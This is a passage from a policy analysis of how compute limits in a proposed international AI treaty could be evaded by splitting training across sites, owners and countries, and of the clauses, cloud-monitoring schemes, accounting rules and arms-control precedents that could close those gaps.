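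The announcement also says that the amendment "closes the distributed training loophole". Rahman's paper says that the amendment makes evasion more expensive and complicated but not impossible. This seems more accurate, because the new limit still applies to each site separately unless an authority can show that the sites form a networked cluster. The amendment helps mainly because having more sites gives authorities more chances to find one.

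These estimates come from a simulation whose main efficiency factors are based on published experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies of the model. The paper extrapolates from these experiments by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. Less favourable assumptions about dividing a model among sites reduce the estimated effective compute by 49 per cent in a network of 2,000 sites.

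Rahman considers it robust that clusters below the registration limit could together exceed existing and proposed training thresholds, but considers the exact values very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The relation between model size, data and quality is also uncertain at this scale, and the values could be too high or too low. Covenant-72B doesn't settle what clusters below the limit could do together, because each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s. Eight B200s amount to about 18 H100-equivalents by NVIDIA's specifications, so each participant would have exceeded MIRI's original limit on its own.

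#### Which version of the agreement applies

MIRI has added the amendment to the definitions in the full text of its agreement, but older wording still appears elsewhere. *Article II*, on the book's website, counts only computing capacity. The 2026 conference paper by Scher and colleagues describes the limit as 16 H100-equivalents without mentioning memory, and refers readers to the full text for the agreement. Anyone copying the definition can identify the amended version by its figure of 1,280 GB.

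Article V of the full text also needs correcting. It still describes a covered cluster as a set of chips with "capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents", and lets chips stay unmonitored if they have "capacity less than 16 H100-equivalents". An owner whose chips exceed only the memory limit could cite this wording to claim an exemption, and a set of exactly 16 H100s fits neither description. Deleting both descriptions and relying on the definition in Article II would solve both problems.

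#### Who would have to register

Rahman expects the amendment to impose little burden on ordinary users. The paper lists research workstations with four to eight chips, servers with 640 GB, rented cloud machines and rendering farms as falling well below the limit. The same passage once mistakenly gives the limit as 4,000 GB, more than three times the proposed figure. To test the claim, the table gives the manufacturers' specifications for common servers, using 16-bit speeds without sparsity.

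| Hardware at one site | Capacity in H100-equivalents (limit: 16) | Memory (limit: 1,280 GB) | Covered because of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight NVIDIA H100s | 8 | 640 GB | Neither |
| Eight NVIDIA H200s | 8 | 1,128 GB | Neither |
| Eight AMD MI300Xs | 10.6 | 1,536 GB | Memory only |
| Eight NVIDIA B200s | 18.2 | 1,440 GB | Both |
| Two servers with eight H200s each | 16 | 2,256 GB | Memory only |

The claim is right for a server with eight H100s. A server with eight H200s is also exempt, but its memory is only 12 per cent below the limit. A standard server with eight MI300Xs, a chip that AMD released in 2023, exceeds the limit, and so would one with seven. Cloud customers would notice little difference, because the machines they rent are usually in large data centres that MIRI's draft covers anyway. The new burden would fall mostly on universities, research institutes and small companies that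 keep one or two such servers on their own premises.

It could also reach rendering farms, depending on what "accelerator memory" means. MIRI's announcement and Rahman's paper both describe the limit in terms of HBM, but the definition doesn't mention HBM. Suppose a film studio has 60 graphics cards, each with 24 GB of GDDR memory. The total is 1,440 GB if GDDR counts and zero if only HBM does. Arguing that graphics cards aren't AI chips may not help the studio, because MIRI's definition of AI chips includes graphics processors and other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose for AI. Limiting the clause to HBM would exempt the studio, but also AI chips that use other types of memory.

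## Adding up compute by owner and by customer

To treat distant sites as one cluster, an authority has to show that their chips are connected or work together. It doesn't need that evidence if the treaty adds up all of a company's compute, wherever the chips are. But drafters then have to define which compute belongs to a company and which companies count as one, and these are questions of company law rather than engineering.

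### Owned, rented or used

Ownership is the easiest link to prove, since sales leave records, but a limit on owned chips doesn't apply to a developer that rents. US export controls had a similar gap for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules didn't cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The export rule of November 2026 narrowed this gap.

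A clause that counts both owned and rented chips counts some of them twice. Suppose a cloud provider owns 300,000 H100-equivalents and rents 60,000 of them to a developer. Both companies would have to count those 60,000. This does little harm if the clause only requires reports, but under a cap of 100,000 the provider would be in violation because of its size, even if none of its customers trained a large model. A drafter can avoid this by counting rented chips only towards the customer's total.

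"Used" is the broadest of the three terms because it also covers chips that a partner lends, a government grants or a contractor operates on the developer's behalf. But the total compute a developer uses includes the compute for answering customers' questions, so a limit low enough to restrict training could stop a popular service. The clause therefore has to count training separately, which requires records of what the chips were used for.

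### Subsidiaries, owners and partners

A treaty could adapt wording from California's SB 53, which applies to developers that have "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Because of the word "initiated", a parent company that directs its subsidiaries to train a model may count as the developer even if it owns no chips. Most of the law's duties fall only on large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, and the law counts affiliates only in the revenue test that decides which developers are large. A treaty could use compute instead of revenue in this test and cover developers that, with their affiliates, "collectively used" more than a given number of operations.

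The law's test for affiliates, common control, is flexible, but applying it takes judgement. A company with 40 per cent of another's shares may have control if the remaining shares are spread among many holders or a contract lets it appoint the directors. An authority would have to read the contracts to find out.

US export law has a more mechanical test. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS (2025) published on 30 September 2025, extends the restrictions on listed foreign companies to any company in which they own at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly, alone or together. Three listed companies with 20 per cent each would bring a fourth company under the rule. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, C is restricted too, although the listed company's economic share in C is only a quarter.

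The rule counts ownership, not control, as Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) points out. A developer that ran six companies but held only 49 per cent of each would pass such a test. The rule is also not in effect. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

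Under the Affiliates Rule, exporters who know that a customer has a listed owner but can't determine the owner's share have to get a licence, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. A treaty could similarly require approval for a large customer whose owners the provider can't identify. Without such a rule, a customer could benefit from keeping its ownership obscure.

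The export rule of November 2026 applies according to a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent. Under the rule, data centres and chip exporters are also expected to check for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. An ultimate-parent test works well for an ordinary corporate group, but if one person directly owns six companies, they have no parent company, and each could count as its own ultimate parent. To add up the compute of all six, a clause has to refer to their beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls them.

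Ownership tests don't cover joint projects between independent companies. If two unrelated developers each contribute 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to one model, each stays below a limit of 10²⁶, even though training the model takes 1.6 × 10²⁶. The treaty could count the whole run towards each partner's total. That would be reasonable for two large companies, but harsh for a university that lent a few servers to help train Covenant-72B.

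Some joint projects may also lack a responsible organiser. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls a run "distributed" if one body coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" if a community contributes the compute without a central coordinator. It found no fully decentralised training system in 2025, although some developers were aiming for one. An entity threshold suits distributed runs much better than decentralised ones, because an authority can calculate the coordinating body's total.

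### Quotas per customer in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 and later rescinded, shows what can go wrong with a quota for each customer. It is among the few detailed examples of compute limits by customer, provider and country.

The rule put most countries in a middle tier between close US allies and countries under an arms embargo. Each customer in this tier could buy chips with a combined TPP of up to 26,900,000 per calendar year without a licence. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) converts this to 1,699 H100-equivalents. Each country in the tier also had a quota of 49,901 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027, but these licence-free purchases didn't count towards it.

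A group that wanted the 146,000 H100-equivalents in the six-site example would have needed 86 separate customers to buy them in one year. If the government had treated the customers as unrelated, none would have exceeded the customer quota, and the country's total would have stayed at zero. A drafter who exempts small quantities from a licence should still count them towards the total.

The quota also reset each January. A customer could have bought 1,699 H100-equivalents in December and another 1,699 in January, because the rule limited how many chips a customer bought each year, not how many it held.

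The rule required customers to certify their compliance and notify BIS when they reached the yearly maximum, and it required advance notice of shipments of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100-equivalents, according to JD Supra. But someone would still have had to recognise that 86 notices came from the same group. Patel and colleagues doubted that the government could do this, and pointed out that the Chinese company Huawei had used a complicated web of shell companies to get chips and chipmaking tools.

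For the largest cloud providers, the rule used percentages instead of fixed quotas. An approved provider had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled compute in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. Percentages influence where a company builds but don't cap its total, so a provider with a million H100-equivalents could have placed 70,000 in a middle-tier country, and one with two million could have placed 140,000.

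The table applies these texts to six companies that each rent one site and have the same parent.

| Text and status in early December 2026 | What links companies | Result for the six |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Common control, for revenue only | One revenue total, but arguably six compute totals |
| Affiliates Rule (suspended until 10 January 2027) | Ownership of at least 50 per cent | All six are restricted if the parent is listed |
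| AI Diffusion Rule, customer quota (rescinded) | No link between customers | Up to six quotas a year |
| Export rule of November 2026 (in force) | Headquarters or ultimate parent | All six are restricted customers if the parent is Chinese, but it is unclear whether their compute counts together |

### An illustrative clause

None of these texts clearly adds up the training compute of a corporate group, so a treaty drafter has to combine elements from several of them. The following wording is the author's own illustration, and the figures in square brackets are placeholders.

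> 1. A person's training compute is the number of operations that the person uses to train AI models in any period of [24] months, in any country, on chips that the person owns, rents or otherwise uses.
> 2. A person's total includes the training compute of all affiliates, counting each operation once. Two persons are affiliates if one controls the other, if the same person or group controls both, or if the same owners together hold at least half of each.
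> 3. If several persons contribute to one training run, the whole run counts towards the total of its organiser and of everyone who contributes more than [1] per cent of it.
> 4. No one may divide a training run among sites, providers or persons to stay below a limit or avoid a report.
> 5. A provider may not supply more than [amount] of compute to a customer whose beneficial owners it can't identify.

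"Person" includes companies and individuals, so paragraph 2 covers six companies with one human owner. Under that paragraph, the group's total in the six-site example is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The period in paragraph 1 can begin on any day, so the count doesn't reset each January.

This clause would need a higher limit than one set for a single run, since a company may train several permitted models. A weakness of paragraph 3 is that a run with no organiser wouldn't count towards anyone's total if more than a hundred contributors each stayed below 1 per cent.

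### What bank reporting rules add

Paragraph 4 borrows an idea from anti-money-laundering law, which has two separate answers to the splitting of transactions. A treaty could use both.

One is to add transactions together. US banks have long had to report cash transactions above $10,000. If a bank knows that two $6,000 cash deposits made at different branches on the same day are for the same person, it has to treat them as one deposit of $12,000. EU law requires customer checks on large occasional transactions, whether the customer makes them in one operation or in several that appear linked. Neither rule depends on why the customer split the money.

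The other approach is to make the splitting itself an offence. If the customer deposits $6,000 at each of two banks, neither bank may have a total to report. But section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code makes it a crime to structure transactions to evade the reporting rules, or to help someone else do so, even if the money comes from a lawful source. In 1994 the US Supreme Court held in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the purpose was to evade a report. A treaty clause should specify whether a violation requires that the developer knew the law or only that it intended to avoid the count.

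The comparison with bank deposits is weaker in other respects. A $12,000 deposit is legal and only triggers a report, so a bank that wrongly adds two deposits together does little damage. Under a treaty that caps compute, wrongly adding two training runs together could stop a lawful one. It is also harder to infer that a company split up its training to evade the cap, because companies have good commercial reasons to use several sites. And when a developer trains in its own data centres, there is no third party like a bank to report it to the authorities.

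Compute is in one respect easier to trace than cash, because the parts of a training run have to share data and separate deposits don't. Sites that train in parallel exchange updates, and a site that continues an earlier stage needs the parameters from that stage. An authority can therefore look for these transfers as well as for a common customer.

### Adding up a customer's cloud jobs

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for cloud providers to find runs that a developer has divided, either into successive stages or into parallel parts. Their method has four steps:

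1. Providers verify each customer's identity and record the hardware, duration, computation and network traffic of each job, without reading the customer's code or data.
2. They label a job as "training" if the customer declares it as such or if its total computation, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers all exceed set thresholds. If only one or two of these do, the label is "potentially training".
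3. For each customer, they add up successive jobs. They also add up simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data, and combinations of the two.
4. If the combined computation or speed is too high, someone inspects the jobs.

Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations in step 2 for a legal limit of 10²⁶. A developer would have to divide a run of 10²⁶ operations into more than a hundred equal parts to keep each below 10²⁴, and the parts could still exceed the speed or bandwidth threshold.

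The speed threshold in step 4 may matter most for detection. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a customer below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years takes about 10¹⁸ operations per second, the peak speed of about 1,070 H100s. In the six-site example, every site is well above that speed, so each provider would mark the customer for inspection even without knowing about the others.

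The speed threshold would cause many false alarms. Many customers who use rented compute to answer users' questions or run scientific simulations could exceed it, and so could a developer who trains several small models. Seferis and Fist prefer unnecessary inspections to missed training runs, and consider the false alarms acceptable because few companies can afford frontier training. But far more companies can rent 1,070 H100s than pay for a frontier run.

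The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, that they can measure the relevant quantities and identify their customers, and that they share records of large jobs with each other or with a central body. It also assumes that developers want to finish a run within about 18 months. Seferis and Fist consider sharing records technically easy. They see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to cooperate.

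Seferis and Fist didn't run their proposed method on providers' records, so there is no measured rate of missed runs or false alarms. They acknowledge that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training.

The method also needs a better rule for related customers. It adds up jobs for each customer identifier, and Seferis and Fist suggest that providers share these identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. Six companies with one owner would then appear as six unrelated codes. The central body would need a confidential register that links each code to a beneficial owner.

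Seferis and Fist identify parallel training with almost no exchange of data as one case in which the method fails. They considered this unproven because the experiments they cite used models of up to about a billion parameters and four servers, and reduced communication by a factor of about 500. They argue that communication at the frontier would be detectable even if it were reduced by a factor of 1,000 or more. Training Covenant-72B has since required about 4,400 times less traffic than sending full updates at every step, because data was exchanged infrequently and compressed. The traffic is still not close to zero, so the failure case remains hypothetical, but the margin is smaller than in the experiments they cite.

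They also treat any traffic with the outside world as suspicious, because a training run normally has none. This assumption is out of date, since large companies now train across several data centres. The traffic can still show which jobs belong together, but it no longer suggests wrongdoing by the developer.

Kryś and colleagues are more doubtful. They write that a provider might notice how much data a job sends and to which internet addresses, but that detecting parallel structuring "will be challenging without information sharing between various cloud providers". If the six-site example involved six providers instead of two, each would see one job exchanging data with five outside addresses, and none would know what the machines at those addresses were doing. Kryś and colleagues also think developers could probably disguise the communication, and that work on customer identification and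 monitoring is too slow to keep up with the risk.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Seferis and Fist assume that providers share records. Kryś and colleagues object that providers don't yet do so, but refer readers to Seferis and Fist for concrete proposals and are unsure how often anyone would attempt structuring.

Since then US law has moved further on identifying customers than on sharing records. A January 2026 rule made "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" a condition for some chip exports to China, to stop the recipient from giving unauthorised parties remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The November 2026 rule requires data centres to investigate their customers' ownership. Under both rules, each business checks its own customers, so nobody yet has the combined record that Seferis and Fist's method needs.

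### A company's own compute account

Cloud records leave out developers that train on their own chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies keep an account of everything they compute. They aim to slow AI development by limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. A treaty that depends on knowing a company's total training compute could use much the same records.

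The account covers all the compute that the company uses, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour). For each job, the company logs the type of chip, the period and the person or account responsible. Other entries depend on the kind of job:

- For research and development, the log includes the code and datasets, the jobs that this job started, and the AI agent, if any, that launched it.
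- For answering customers, it includes the model, the amount of text and whether the output later feeds into training. It also includes the text itself, unless the customer has a contract under which the company doesn't keep data.
- For the company's own use of its models, it also shows which research jobs they launched.
- For safety monitoring, it shows which jobs the monitor was watching.

The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. It classifies the jobs with a mixture of AI and human review. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64 per cent of the compute goes to research to improve capabilities, 21 per cent to answering customers and the rest to safeguards and other research, apart from 7 per cent that is idle. The customer share includes 2 percentage points whose output goes back into training,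 and counting these as capabilities work raises that category to 66 per cent. How such compute is classified matters for a treaty because generating training data can take more compute than changing the parameters, as it did for INTELLECT-2.

The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include these reports in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability for false statements.

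Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and no audit has yet tested it.

An error of 6 per cent may be acceptable for a limit on shares, but it is large for a limit on a single run. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6 per cent of total compute is the work of 60,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. A run could therefore exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and still fall within the margin of error. Larger companies would need more accurate accounts, because the same percentage error represents more compute.

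The log would also need an identifier for each training run, so that an auditor could group the run's jobs from different sites and months. Dean and Larsen's list for research jobs includes code and datasets but doesn't require the name of the model, so an auditor could calculate how much compute went into research without knowing how much went into each model.

Dean and Larsen include using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work among the possible loopholes. They recommend that companies explicitly declare that they do neither. A company could account accurately for every chip it lists but leave out part of the training done by a partner or an unlisted subsidiary. Auditors could find unreported rented capacity by comparing the company's account with cloud providers' customer records. Comparing records across rival states raises separate problems of access and trust.

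### Whether concentrated ownership keeps totals countable

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that developers could evade customer checks based on the compute used at each facility by splitting a training run across several facilities. He wrote shortly after the 2024 veto of SB 1047. He points out that anyone who wanted to avoid the checks could use a published threshold to work out how small to make each part of a run. Perhaps three or four parts would be enough.

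Ball also objects more broadly that a fixed threshold applies to more companies as compute gets cheaper. If the government raises the threshold to spare small firms, more efficient methods let developers build powerful models below it. He expects attempts at control to drive AI development out of sight, and would rather governments prepare for its effects.

In Transformer, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call such fears overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even if the training is spread over several sites. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of compute. If providers shared this information through a joint programme, they could stop a customer from dividing a run among them. Transformer adds that large data centres and the fibre between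 them would be hard to build in secret, but that reinforcement learning could weaken this argument because it needs less communication.

Technical developments have mostly supported Ball. He didn't know whether developers could train one model in data centres with different owners, over long distances or on different kinds of chips. Independent participants have since trained Covenant-72B together over the internet, NVIDIA has trained a model across 1,000 km, and Decoupled DiLoCo can use several generations of chips in one training run. Google's test across four regions needed only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, so Transformer's point about conspicuous new fibre is now weaker.

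Events so far have supported Transformer's view of who can train the largest models. Training runs over the internet, such as Covenant-72B, remain far smaller than those of the large companies. Kryś and colleagues expect this gap to continue, since companies with the most chips can also adopt any improvement in distributed training. They point out that low-communication methods change where a developer can use compute, but don't reduce how much it needs.

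Ball's argument about splitting training runs applies to a limit on each facility but not to a limit on each company, because dividing a run among four sites leaves the developer's total unchanged. For a limit near 10²⁶ FLOP, that total is practical to calculate because there are only a dozen owners and their largest customers to count. His argument about falling costs is harder to answer. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 10²⁵ in two years, and many more companies will be able to train it.

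Transformer's reassurance also depends on the information-sharing programme, which was only a suggestion when the article appeared. The US rules of 2026 don't appear to create one. Concentrated ownership makes it feasible to add up a developer's compute across providers, but so far no authority has the records to do it.

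## Limits on a whole run and on a country's total

A limit on each company can fail when independent companies train one model together, and a limit on each site fails when one company uses many sites. A limit on the training run covers both cases, because it counts the operations that go into a model regardless of who performs them or where. Drafters still have to decide which operations belong to the run, and which government must report and stop a run that crosses borders.

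Article IV of MIRI's draft is the most detailed example. A state must report any run above 10²² FLOP before it begins and may not permit one above 10²⁴. The report must include the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China then approve the run in writing. During the run, the agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. It can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even from the 10²⁴ limit.

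Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, which gives the technical body a way to control split runs without defining a cluster. The draft includes "parallelism strategies" among AI methods, so the body could leave low-communication training off the list or approve it only for declared sites.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them openly. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they can try to prevent large changes to them. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit allows a further run using about 3 per cent of that compute.

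### Which operations to count

Pre-training is one of several stages that make a model more capable. A developer may use another model to write synthetic training data before pre-training begins. After pre-training, the developer fine-tunes the model and applies reinforcement learning, and may resume training from the finished parameters months later. The table shows a hypothetical model under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

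| Stage | Operations in FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning | 0.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning: changing the parameters | 0.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating synthetic data with another model | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.02 × 10²⁶ |
| A later run that starts from the finished parameters | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.18 × 10²⁶ |

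The model uses 60 per cent of the limit if a clause counts only pre-training, but exceeds it by 18 per cent if the clause counts everything. No stage after pre-training looks large on its own. In reinforcement learning, generating the answers takes four times as much compute as updating the parameters, the same ratio as for INTELLECT-2.

EU law counts compute more broadly than any other law in force. Under the preamble to the AI Act, cumulative compute covers the activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything the same provider does after the large pre-training run as development of the same model, even after release. The hypothetical provider would therefore probably have to count the full 1.18 × 10²⁶.

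The wording of California's SB 53 is narrower. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, but its definition, quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, doesn't mention synthetic data. If generating answers counts as part of reinforcement learning, the hypothetical model's total without the synthetic data stage is 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the law covers it. If not, the total falls to 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the law doesn't cover it.

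MIRI's draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings. Generating synthetic data in advance changes no parameters, so on a literal reading it doesn't count. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers as it learns, so a developer could reduce its counted compute by producing the same kind of answers beforehand in a separate job. Adding "and any computation that generates training data for it" to the definition would close this gap.

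That addition should cover only data that the developer generates or orders, because a developer can't know how much compute produced the AI-written text on the public web. Drafters also have to decide how to count the compute when five models learn from the same synthetic data. If the aim is to estimate each model's capability, the compute used to generate the data should count in full toward each model, since all five benefit from it. In a company's or a country's total, it should count only once.

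A broader count is harder for outsiders to check. In its annual review of the definitions in California's SB 53, first due by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated the calculation is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. Pre-training compute is relatively easy to predict, calculate and verify. Compute used to generate synthetic data is hard to verify because the records may consist of thousands of small jobs that look like ordinary use of a model.

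Estimates also have a margin of error. The Commission's guidelines let providers calculate compute either from the hardware and its running time or from the model's size and the amount of data, and accept an error of up to 30 per cent. This is tolerable when crossing a threshold only triggers duties, but under a cap of 10²⁶, a run estimated at 8 × 10²⁵ could use 1.04 × 10²⁶. An authority that accepts the same error should approve only runs estimated at up to about 7.7 × 10²⁵, or require a running count and stop the run when it reaches the limit.

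### Runs that start from earlier parameters

A model's total should include the compute of any earlier model whose parameters it starts from. Otherwise a developer can split one long run into stages that are counted separately, as in the six-stage variant of the six-site example. MIRI's draft has no such rule. It also couldn't apply one strictly to models older than the agreement, since many of them are already above 10²⁴. For these older models, a treaty could add up all training after it enters into force and apply the 10²³ limit to that sum.

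A developer can also make several models from the same base. Suppose it trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then makes five specialised versions, training each with another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each version has a total of 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below a limit of 10²⁶. The five branches should not be added together, because no version benefits from the training of the other four. But if the developer then averages the parameters of all five into a single model, that model benefits from all the branches, and its total of 1.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds the limit.

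DiLoCo repeats this branching and averaging many times, with each site training its own branch between exchanges. A clause that traces parameters back through only one branch could assign 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to each site in the six-site example and miss the true total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The clause should therefore count every operation that contributed to the final parameters through any branch, and count it only once.

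Existing laws are more likely to miss part of the total compute when another company does the later training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold keeps small firms that adapt a large model from being counted as providers. But if each company in a chain compares its own addition with the compute of the model it received, eight additions of just under a third multiply the total almost tenfold without any company exceeding the threshold.

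SB 53 has a different gap. Suppose one company openly releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10²⁵. If the definition counts both companies' work, the result is a frontier model of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But neither company reaches the threshold alone, so neither is a "frontier developer", and the law could cover the model without covering either company that made it. A treaty can avoid this by making whoever carries out the last stage responsible for checking the combined total before starting.

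### Who reports a run in three countries

Under Article IV, each state has to report runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction". This works when a company, its staff and its chips are all in one country. In the six-site example, the chips are in three countries, the developer may be based in a fourth, and the engineers who manage the run may be in a fifth. The draft doesn't specify which of these connections puts the developer within a state's jurisdiction, or whether a cloud provider that only rents out chips "conducts" the run.

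| State that must report | In the six-site example | When the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer has its seat | One state reports 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer's seat is outside the treaty, or no company organises the run |
| Where the chips are | Three states each report 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Nobody adds up the shares, or some chips are outside the treaty |
| Where people control the run | Usually one state reports 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Staff in several countries share control, or control moves during the run |

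The developer's seat, meaning the state where it is registered, is the best basis for reporting because the developer knows the whole total. It is a poor basis for enforcement because that state may have no power over chips on another continent. Companies can also choose their seat, so if only some states join a treaty, a rule based on seat alone would give developers a reason to register in a state that hasn't joined while still renting the same chips.

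A state that hosts chips can inspect them and cut off their power, but it may not realise that it has something to report. If a run of 2.4 × 10²² FLOP is divided equally among three countries, each hosts 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below MIRI's reporting threshold, although the whole run is more than twice the threshold. Article IV applies to the run, so on the better reading a report is due. But a government that knows only about its own share would conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report.

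Control is the hardest connection to establish, because the person who starts the run, the manager who approves it and the program that combines the updates can be in different countries. Control is still useful as a fallback when a developer registers a shell company in one state and runs everything from another.

The EU's AI Act also establishes jurisdiction through the market. It applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the provider is based or where it trained the model. This solves the cross-border problem for duties tied to a product. It doesn't help a treaty meant to prevent training, because a developer may never release the model or may do so only after training ends.

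Several other provisions of Article IV are also written for training at a single site. Inspectors must be "physically present at the training facility", and reviewers may examine code and data there. A split run has several training facilities, and the draft doesn't specify whether inspectors must be at all of them. A state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the rest of the run can continue when one site drops out, so one state could fully comply without stopping the training.

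The technical body in MIRI's draft would receive all the reports and share them with the United States and China, so it could combine reports on different parts of a run. But the draft has no common label to show that reports from three states concern the same run.

Older arms control treaties list several connections between a country and a banned activity instead of choosing one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 forbade battleships above a certain size "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any party. A shipyard in one country therefore couldn't build an oversized ship for another. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each state to prohibit anyone on its territory from carrying out banned activities, to prevent those activities in any place under its control, and to extend its criminal law to its own nationals abroad. That last duty covers only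 individuals, so a compute treaty that copied it would have to add companies, which carry out almost all large training runs.

Overlapping duties do no harm in a prohibition, because several states can all be obliged to stop the same run. Reporting, however, requires one state to be in charge of the total. The following illustrative wording, which doesn't come from any existing draft, combines the two approaches.

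> 1. A run's total includes every operation that contributes to the model's final parameters, at any site and by any person, including those in earlier runs and in the generation of training data. Each operation counts once.
> 2. No Party may carry out a run above [limit]. Each Party shall prevent such runs by or for persons under its jurisdiction, and on chips in its territory.
> 3. Before a run above [lower threshold] begins, the Party where the organiser has its seat shall report the whole run and obtain a run number. Each Party that hosts part of the run shall report its share under that number.
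> 4. If the organiser's seat is outside the territory of the Parties, or the run has no organiser, the Party that hosts the largest share shall report the whole run.
> 5. If the run exceeds its approved total, each Party shall stop the part in its territory.

Paragraph 4 would be difficult to apply to a run like Covenant-72B, where participants join and leave and the largest share may change from week to week. The technical body could name a responsible state in such cases. The clause does not cover chips in a country that has not joined, but paragraph 2 would still forbid a member state's company from using them for a run above the limit.

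### How arms control paired two limits

A treaty can also limit the total compute in a state's territory or under its control. Several arms control treaties combined a limit on each item with a limit on the total, and they show what goes wrong when either limit is missing.

#### Ships and fleets

The Washington treaty limited each battleship or battlecruiser to 35,000 tons. It also capped each fleet's total replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. These totals allowed exactly 15, nine and five ships of the maximum size. A navy could build a larger number of smaller ships, but that didn't raise its total limit.

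Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, each cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but there was no limit on the number of cruisers or their combined tonnage. Navies responded by building many cruisers close to the maximum. The London Naval Treaty corrected this eight years later, in 1930, by limiting the total tonnage of cruisers with the larger guns to 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. The 1922 limit on each cruiser is the closest historical parallel to a per-facility limit on compute.

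The 1922 naval treaty limited both the size of each aircraft carrier and each country's total carrier tonnage, but it counted only carriers above 10,000 tons. Japan designed the carrier Ryūjō to be smaller so that it would not count towards its total. The London treaty then extended the definition to carriers of any size. Drafters of a compute treaty face the same choice over small clusters. If clusters below a minimum size are exempt from inspection, they should still count towards the national total, at least as an estimate.

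#### Single and group explosions

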